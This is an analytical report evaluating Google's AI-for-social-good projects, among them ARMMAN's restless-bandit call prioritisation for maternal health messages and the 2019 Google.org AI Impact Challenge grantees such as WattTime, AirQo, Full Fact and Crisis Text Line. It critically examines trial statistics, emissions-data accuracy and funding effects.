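ARMMAN's program mMitra sends women a recorded message of a minute or two each week, from pregnancy until the child's first birthday. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 22% drop out within three months. A phone call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but ARMMAN can call only a small share of the women each week.

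Google's researchers first tried predicting which women would drop out. This produced a long list with no order of priority for each week's calls. It also did not always identify women whom a call could help, since a woman at high risk may have lost her phone. The researchers switched to a method called the restless bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits." A gambler with several machines must decide which to play, and these machines are restless because their odds change even when nobody plays them.

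In ARMMAN's case each woman is a machine. In any week she is either listening or not, and she has some chance of switching by the next week. A call changes that chance. Suppose staff can make one call, and neither Asha nor Meena is listening:

| | Asha | Meena |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of listening next week with a call | 90% | 40% |
| Once listening, chance of still listening a week later | 60% | 90% |

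The call should go to Meena because its effect on her lasts longer. Someone looking only one week ahead would call Asha, since the call raises her chance of listening by 40 percentage points and Meena's by 30. But Asha drifts in and out whether or not she gets a call. Two weeks after the call, it adds only 4 points to Asha's chance of listening (59% with the call, 55% without) and 24 points to Meena's (42% with, 18% without). Over all later weeks, the call gives Asha about 0.4 extra weeks of listening and Meena 1.5.

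With thousands of women, there are too many possible schedules to compare, so the researchers used a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. In this method, the planner earns a hypothetical bonus for not calling a woman this week. Her Whittle index is the smallest bonus that makes not calling her as good as calling her. A higher index means that a call would do more good, so staff phone the women with the highest indices.

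The method needs each woman's probabilities, which are unknown when she enrolls. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, estimated them using data from 4,238 earlier participants. Few of these women had ever received a call, so the researchers had to pool them into 40 groups with similar listening habits. They then trained a model to place a new woman in a group based on details such as her age, education and income.

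### The field study

Mate and colleagues tested the method on 23,003 women over seven weeks from April 2021, randomly assigning them to three groups. In one group, ARMMAN's staff phoned only women who asked for a call. In the other two, they made an average of 225 calls a week, following the order of enrollment in one and the bandit method's advice in the other. A woman counted as listening if she stayed on at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week.

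| Group | Women | Weeks of listening lost |
|---|---|---|
| No calls from staff | 7,667 | 1,944 |
| Calls in order of enrollment | 7,668 | 1,843 |
| Calls chosen by the bandit method | 7,668 | 1,322 |

The last column shows how far the number of listeners was below its starting level each week, summed over all weeks. The bandit group's total was 32% lower than that of the group without calls. If the calls had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about 4% of the time (p = 0.044). Calling in order of enrollment made no clear difference (p = 0.74).

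The 32% amounts to a small gain per woman. The method saved 622 weeks of listening among 7,668 women, or about one week for every 12 women. This took about 1,575 calls, roughly 2.5 for each week saved. That may still be worthwhile for a nonprofit that was going to make the calls anyway.

The evidence that the bandit method beats a simpler one is also weaker than the evidence that it beats making no calls. Its advantage over calling in order of enrollment had a p-value of 0.098, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. In the first week, all of the bandit method's calls went to women who were not listening, while 36% of the enrollment-order calls went to women who already were. Calling only non-listeners, which could be done from a spreadsheet, might have captured part of the gain, but the field study did not test this.

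A later trial with 9,000 women gives a better idea of what to expect. Verma and colleagues report that the original training method cut losses in listening by 10% compared with no calls, far less than in the first study, while a newer method cut them by 31%. The original method rewarded the model for accurately predicting each woman's probabilities. The newer one rewards it for the listening that its choice of calls would produce, so the model need not be accurate about women who would not be called anyway.

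ARMMAN used the system from April 2022, and it served more than 350,000 mothers before the project ended in the summer of 2025.

### Who paid for it

Google's researchers built the models for free, and Google.org gave money. In February, ARMMAN (2021) announced a $530,000 Google.org grant to help extend the system to 300,000 women and children. IndiaMedToday (2021) called it "another $530,000," which fits ARMMAN's statement that Google.org and Google Research had both already funded the project.

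In its announcement, ARMMAN also mentions a cut of "up to 32%" in the risk of dropping out. This figure can't come from the field study, which began two months after the announcement.

In 2025 ARMMAN joined a Google.org program for generative AI with a chatbot that advises nurse-midwives on high-risk pregnancies. ARMMAN reports that the chatbot has answered more than 25,000 clinical questions. This count measures use and is little evidence of whether the answers improved care.

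### From listening to health

Listening had gone up, but a first survey found no clear difference in health knowledge or habits between women who got AI-chosen calls and women who got none (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024, *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health*).

A second trial enrolled 34,453 women and is the source of Google's main health claims. In Tambe and Taneja's *Making every call count*, Google's researchers write that the women whom the model prioritized were about 22% more likely to take iron supplements, 28% more likely to take calcium, and nearly 9% more able to report their baby's birth weight correctly. The trial's own report, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), gives the shares behind those percentages:

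| Answer | No calls | AI-chosen calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

These gains would be worthwhile if real, but there are several reasons to doubt them. The survey had 23 questions, so about one would typically pass the 0.05 cutoff by chance. None of the three results would remain significant after a standard correction for testing that many questions. They also come from only two of the trial's three cohorts. The third showed no significant difference, which the researchers attributed to the women in it already listening more.

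The two groups were also selected differently. The researchers surveyed women in the first group only if they had answered the health worker's call, but could not apply that filter to the second group, whom nobody had called. People who answer the phone may also be more likely to take their supplements.

The difference in the birth-weight result may reflect the babies' weights rather than the mothers' knowledge. In both groups, 99% of mothers said they knew the weight. The scoring counted an answer as correct if it was 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more, so a mother who accurately reported a smaller baby would apparently get no credit.

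Finally, the trial compared calling women chosen by the AI with making no calls. Even a solid result would show that calls help, but not that using the AI to choose the women helps.

The effectiveness of the messages also limits how much good extra listening can do. *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2020) compared women who received mMitra's messages with women who did not. The recipients did better on four of 22 health practices, including giving birth in a hospital, and worse on two. The study's main outcome was anemia, but too many clinic records were missing to assess it.

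ARMMAN helps run Kilkari, the Indian government's much larger message service, which has had a stricter test. In *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 5,095 women to receive Kilkari messages or not. They found no significant effect on exclusive breastfeeding, the main outcome, and a small rise in contraceptive use.

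Google's researchers have also worked on the timing of Kilkari's calls. Their model learns which of seven daily time slots suits each woman, and speeds this up by assuming that many women share a few common patterns. *Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a pilot with about 13,000 women, mothers answered 46.3% of the calls the model timed and 44.8% of those made at random times. Google publicly cites an improvement of "up to 12%," which is the gain in the best of the seven slots, excluding women who nearly always or never answered. The overall gain of 1.5 percentage points is small, but achieving it takes no staff time, and Kilkari calls millions of women.

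### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's software for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, ran into trouble at an earlier stage, when it moved from the laboratory to the clinic. It had matched specialists on stored photographs of the retina. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported that when nurses used it in 11 Thai clinics, it rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had no darkened room to take them in. Slow internet connections delayed results, and patients whose photographs were rejected might have to travel to a distant hospital even if their eyes were healthy. These problems were serious but fixable. In a later Thai study of more than 7,000 patients, published in 2022, the software detected about 91% of sight-threatening cases. In 2024 Google licensed it to partners in India and Thailand,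 which committed to providing six million free screenings over ten years.

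## Google.org's AI grants, from the 2019 competition to 2026

Google.org received 2,602 proposals from 119 countries for the AI Impact Challenge, and in May 2019 it chose 20 to share $25 million. It has since made further rounds of AI grants, most recently $36 million for science in October 2026. Some of the 2019 projects grew well beyond their original plans. But Google.org does not appear to have published an evaluation of all 20, so the evidence of their results comes from the grantees and a few outsiders.

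### How the competition worked

For-profit companies whose project had a charitable purpose could apply alongside nonprofits, academics and social enterprises, according to *Google puts up $25 million for AI research to help humanity, Earth* (Baron, 2018). Groups in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria could not apply, according to *Google Will Award $25 Million for A.I. for Social Good* (Wallace, 2018).

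Google later published its selection criteria in a report on the applications, *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*. More than 200 technical and subject experts, from inside and outside the company, judged each proposal on:

- its potential for impact
- whether AI made something possible that otherwise would not be
- feasibility, including access to data
- whether it could grow or serve as a model for others
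- responsibility, including consistency with Google's AI Principles

An international panel then reviewed the finalists and made the final choice. Jacquelline Fuller, the head of Google.org, told applicants in *Google AI Impact Challenge* (2019) that she was on the panel. Wallace describes the judges as Google executives and outside experts.

Fewer than 1% of the proposals won. The average award was $1.25 million, and VentureBeat's *Google awards $25 million in global AI impact grants* (2019) put the range at roughly $500,000 to $2 million. As promised, the winners also got coaching, cloud credits and a place in a six-month accelerator.

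### What Google.org learned from the applications

Health was the most popular subject, with 27% of proposals, followed by the environment with 16% and education with 12%. A third of the proposals came from the United States. The application was in English, which probably reduced the number from other countries.

Of the applicants, 55% of nonprofits had no experience with AI, while 85% of universities already used it. More than 70% of all proposals relied on existing AI software, so most applicants needed people to clean data and run the programs more than people to invent new algorithms.

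Google's first lesson was that machine learning is not always the right tool. Several organizations wanted to use deep learning to match people with legal information. Google's reviewers thought a rules-based system would do the job faster and more cheaply. Such a system follows written instructions, such as showing the eviction page to anyone who says their landlord has told them to leave. It is also easier to explain to users. Google did not say how many proposals had this problem.

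Many applicants were also working separately on the same problems. More than 30 proposed using AI to identify and manage crop pests, and Google suggested that they share photographs and code. It funded one such project, by the Indian nonprofit Wadhwani AI. Other teams proposed mapping disaster damage from satellite images but had no plan for getting the maps to anyone who could act on them.

Some applicants had detailed plans for testing their models for bias and protecting personal data. Others agreed that responsibility mattered but had no plans. Google concluded that organizations wanted to act responsibly but did not know how.

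These lessons are sensible, and Google deserves credit for including the first, which discourages some people from using AI. But the report came out in September 2019, four months after the awards, so it could describe only what applicants hoped to do. VentureBeat's *Google report assesses how AI can best serve humanity* explains that Google analyzed the applications with language-processing software and interviewed some applicants and winners.

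### WattTime and the emissions map

WattTime, an American environmental nonprofit, won $1.7 million to use satellites to measure carbon emissions from all the world's large power plants. WattTime (2019) planned to train AI to look for several signs that a plant was running, such as visible smoke and heat near its smokestacks, and check them against one another. Its partners included the World Resources Institute and Carbon Tracker, a think tank.

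The announcement prompted other organizations to ask whether the method would work for other sources of emissions. According to WattTime's *Climate TRACE*, this led in July 2020 to a coalition of the same name, with former US vice president Al Gore among its founders. The coalition now has more than 100 members and publishes its data and methods for free. Its data covered 901 million sites and other sources of emissions in October 2026, according to Climate TRACE's *Independent Greenhouse Gas Emissions Tracking*.

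That number is weak evidence of accuracy. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) compared the coalition's figures for 1,791 US power plants with Vulcan, a database that Gurney's laboratory builds from smokestack monitors and fuel records.

Climate TRACE estimates a plant's emissions by multiplying its maximum output by its capacity factor, the share of that maximum it produces, and by the carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity. For some plants, a machine-learning model estimates the capacity factor from plumes of water vapor in satellite images. For the rest, Climate TRACE used the national average for that type of fuel. If a plant runs at 60% of capacity and the national average is 40%, the estimate will be a third too low.

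The results for 2019 were very different for the two methods:

| | Satellite and AI | National average |
|---|---|---|
| Plants compared | 65 | 1,726 |
| Difference from Vulcan in total emissions | −5.8% | −14.0% |
| Average difference per plant | −1.1% | −50.0% |
| Plants within 20% of Vulcan's figure | 43% | 9% |

The AI method, the part closest to what Google.org paid for, did much better. Its average error was nearly zero, but partly because overestimates and underestimates canceled out. Its estimates were off by over 20% for more than half of the 65 plants it covered in the comparison. Climate TRACE had used it mostly for big plants. Those 65 made up under 4% of the plants compared but about 30% of the emissions that Climate TRACE estimated for the whole group. Worldwide, the AI method covered 12.5% of the plants in the database.

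Satellites are also least needed in the United States, because power plants there already report their emissions. WattTime originally aimed to cover countries that publish no such data, and the American comparison can't show how well the method works in those countries.

Gurney's team has since examined road traffic. Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE* reports that the coalition's figures for vehicle emissions in 260 US cities were on average 70% below Vulcan's. Gavin McCormick, who runs WattTime and co-founded Climate TRACE, disputed this in Gizmodo's *This AI-Powered Carbon Emissions Database Has an Embarrassing Error, Study Claims*. He pointed out that the coalition's total for US road transport in 2021 was 1.5 billion tonnes, close to the official 1.45 billion, and said its own checks against city data had not found such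 a gap. The national total could be right even if the city figures are too low, if Climate TRACE assigns too much of the traffic to places outside cities, but a mayor using the data would then have the wrong figure for their city.

Helping to start a free global database is a very good return on $1.7 million. There seems to be no estimate yet of how much the data has reduced emissions.

### Air monitors in Kampala

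AirQo, a project at Makerere University in Uganda, builds low-cost air sensors and uses AI to predict local pollution. Standard monitoring stations are too expensive for many African cities. AirQo began before the Google grant. Its leader, Engineer Bainomugisha (Engineer is a first name), recalled in *At least 600 air quality monitors deployed across Africa* (Etyang, 2025) that it started with three devices on a motorbike in Kampala.

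The 2019 grant came with coaching from Google and DeepMind staff, according to Google's *Meet the man on a mission to clean up Africa’s air*. In October 2021 Google gave AirQo another $3 million to expand to ten cities in five countries (Nile Post's *Makerere to expand its air quality monitoring project to other African countries*). AirQo had placed just over 100 monitors by then. By July 2025 it had about 600, and ITWeb Africa's *AI helps African universities tackle air pollution* reports that it now works with authorities in 24 countries.

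This is probably the clearest case of a grantee expanding the work Google.org had funded. It is harder to tell whether the air is any cleaner. Google writes that government agencies use the forecasts to improve air quality, but gives no measured improvement. Bainomugisha told ITWeb Africa that cleaner air also depends on electric vehicles, cleaner stoves and other products that many people cannot afford or find for sale.

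### Full Fact and the end of Google's money

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, won a grant worth $2 million (£1.6 million), according to *Full Fact secures $2 million Google AI grant to fight misinformation*. In *Funding*, the charity lists three payments under the competition's name, which add up to about £627,000. The larger figure may include the value of staff time, since seven Google developers also worked with the charity for six months. They helped build tools that pick out claims by politicians, group them by topic and find the same claims in news reports, social media and parliamentary records.

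Google kept funding Full Fact after the original grant ended. In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that it had received more than £1 million in 2024 from Google or funds that Google supports, and that Google had since cut all of this money or let it lapse. Tobitt (2026) puts the charity's total income for 2024 at £2.9 million, so more than a third came from Google or funds it supports. Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, and probably now publishes fewer fact checks.

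Full Fact believes that Google wanted to please the Trump administration. It has no direct evidence of this, but Google was also pulling back from fact-checking elsewhere. Google stopped funding the Australian service AAP FactCheck, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), and retired a feature that highlighted fact checks in search results, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2025). These decisions fit Full Fact's explanation, but Google may instead have decided that fact-checking was no longer worth the money.

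The tools survived because Full Fact owns the rights to them, and its technology team is still developing them. Full Fact has also found other funding, including £400,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for a project to measure how accurate AI models are.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line, an American charity, counsels people in distress by text message. Google.org funded it to improve how it assigns texters to counselors and so shorten their wait. A later dispute over the charity's data concerned a different use of it.

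The charity's board had let its founder set up a for-profit company, Loris.ai, in which the charity kept a large share. danah boyd, a technology researcher who sat on the board, explains in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that Loris was meant to sell training based on what the counselors had learned. Some directors hoped the income would pay for the crisis service. boyd hoped that if more people learned these skills, fewer would need a crisis line.

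Loris eventually sold AI customer service software developed partly with anonymized crisis conversations. Three days after Politico reported this in January 2022, the charity stopped sharing data with Loris and asked it to delete the data it had. The charity told the BBC that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020 (BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*).

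The charity argued that texters had agreed to its terms, which it sent in an automatic reply to their first message. boyd had never believed that people in crisis read those terms. EPIC (2022), an American privacy group, had supported the charity's efforts to share data safely with academics, but wrote that commercial use "crosses an ethical line" no matter how carefully the data is cleaned.

If Loris was using the data until about 2020, the sharing probably overlapped with Google.org's review in early 2019. Google checked every shortlisted application against its AI Principles, but an application describes one project, and it is unclear whether the reviewers knew about Loris. To judge how responsibly a charity handles data, a funder would have to ask about all the charity's data, including data the funded project doesn't use.

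The funded work also raised the hard question of whom to help first. When there are too few counselors, software reads people's first messages and moves those who seem to be in most danger to the front of the queue. boyd writes that the signals the software relies on can be biased, but still prefers using them to answering in order of arrival, because a minute can matter during a suicide attempt.

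### The other sixteen

Much less is known about the other grantees. Their plans, which Google listed in 2019, ranged from spotting illegal mines in Colombia to helping refugees find jobs in Europe. The MSF Foundation, part of Doctors Without Borders, wanted to help medical staff choose the right antibiotic. New York University planned to work with the city's fire department on response times, and the Trevor Project planned to assess suicide risk among young LGBTQ people who contact it.

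WattTime, AirQo, Full Fact and Crisis Text Line are among the grantees that attracted the most attention, good or bad, so they do not show how the typical project did. To show that, Google.org would need to report what each of the 20 grantees built, whether anyone still uses it, and what changed for the people it was meant to help. Google.org asked applicants for a "clear path to significant, real-world social impact," so it should have had something to compare the results with.

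### From social good to science

Google.org next tied its AI grants to the United Nations' development goals. Through AI for the Global Goals, it picked 15 projects, including a toolkit to help rural midwives detect complications in newborns. Google's *15 projects using AI to reach the UN’s Global Goals* describes the evaluators as experts from across Google.

Google.org has also run accelerators for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In *Here's the next cohort of the Google.org Accelerator*, Carter (2025) announced 20 participants, with $30 million and six months of technical training. The program supported ARMMAN's chatbot for nurse-midwives.

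In October 2026, Google.org awarded $36 million to 17 organizations in its AI for Science challenge (Johnson, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*, 2026). The average grant was about $2.1 million, compared with $1.5 million in the 2025 accelerator and $1.25 million in 2019. More than 3,000 organizations had applied, according to ITWeb's *UCT gets R26m Google grant for AI drug research* (2026).

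One of the winners, the University of Cape Town, got $1.6 million to study how genetic differences affect the way Africans process medicines. Genetic prescribing guidelines are based mostly on data from European and East Asian populations. The researchers will use AI to predict which variants in more than 50 genes matter most and then test the strongest predictions in the laboratory, starting with drugs for tuberculosis, HIV and malaria.

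That autumn, Georgia Tech (2026) also announced $5 million from Google.org to help more American scientists use AI, and *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, 2026) announced $13 million for 148 doctoral researchers. Together with AI for Science, these grants total $54 million for research in about a month, more than twice the 2019 prize pool.

The terms Google uses for this work have changed along with the funding. In 2019 it introduced the winners as part of "Google's AI for Social Good program." Google.org now groups its work under "Knowledge, Skills & Learning," "Scientific Progress" and "Stronger Communities." Alex Diaz was Google.org's head of AI for Social Good until at least 2024. Leslie Yeh, who spoke for Google.org about the Cape Town grant, is its director of scientific progress. Google does not seem to have formally retired the old name, but it no longer uses that name to organize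 the grants.

Some of this is relabeling. The Cape Town project would have fit the 2018 call, and Google describes AI for Science as about climate and health. The fellowships and the Georgia Tech grant are a bigger change, because they support researchers rather than organizations that serve people directly. Universities are better prepared to use AI than most charities. But in its 2019 report, Google.org singled out academic teams as needing to plan how anyone would use their results, and more of its money now goes to such teams.

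Google now uses the word "resilience" for its disaster work. In *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, Matias and Brandt (2026) describe Google's goal that "no one should be surprised by a natural disaster." Under their plan, Google builds the forecasting technology, shows the warnings in its products, and supports partners such as governments and aid agencies. As part of that support, Google.org is to mobilize philanthropic funding "to build stronger communities."

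Google.org's role in the crisis plan is narrower than its role in 2019. WattTime and Full Fact brought Google.org their own ideas, whereas the crisis plan's funding helps partners use systems such as Flood Hub. That can be a good use of the money, because a forecast is more useful when somebody pays for the response. But it also makes Google.org's philanthropy harder to distinguish from Google's efforts to get its technology adopted. The science challenge, however, was still an open competition for other people's projects.

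### Do the grants promote Google's products?

The free cloud credits gave grantees a reason to become paying customers. Critics can also point to Google's 2019 report, which lists 12 guides, tools and data collections as resources, all from Google or its subsidiary Kaggle. In the report, Google also advised governments to make cloud services easier to use by relaxing data localization rules, which require organizations to keep data inside a country. That change might help a small nonprofit, and it would certainly help a company that sells cloud services across borders, as Google does.

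Grantees did benefit, though. Few charities could have hired seven Google developers for six months, and AirQo would have struggled to buy the advice it got from DeepMind. The report also recommended that some applicants use simpler software, which suggests that its purpose was not just to promote AI.

Google.org asks grantees to make their work open-source when they can do so responsibly. Climate TRACE shares its data and methods, and the Cape Town team has promised to release its software, models and data. This lets other groups reuse the work and limits how much control Google can gain over it. It does less to reduce cloud costs, since open-source code still needs servers to run on. Full Fact earns some money by licensing its tools, so the policy evidently allows grantees to sell what they build.

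Google has not published figures on how many grantees became paying cloud customers, so outsiders can't tell how well the grants worked as marketing. Full Fact is the best-documented case of a grantee harmed by relying on Google, and the harm came from losing the money, not from being tied to the technology. Google.org could meet much of the objection by offering the value of the credits in cash and letting each grantee choose its own supplier. Longer notice before funding ends would help more with the risk that Full Fact faced.
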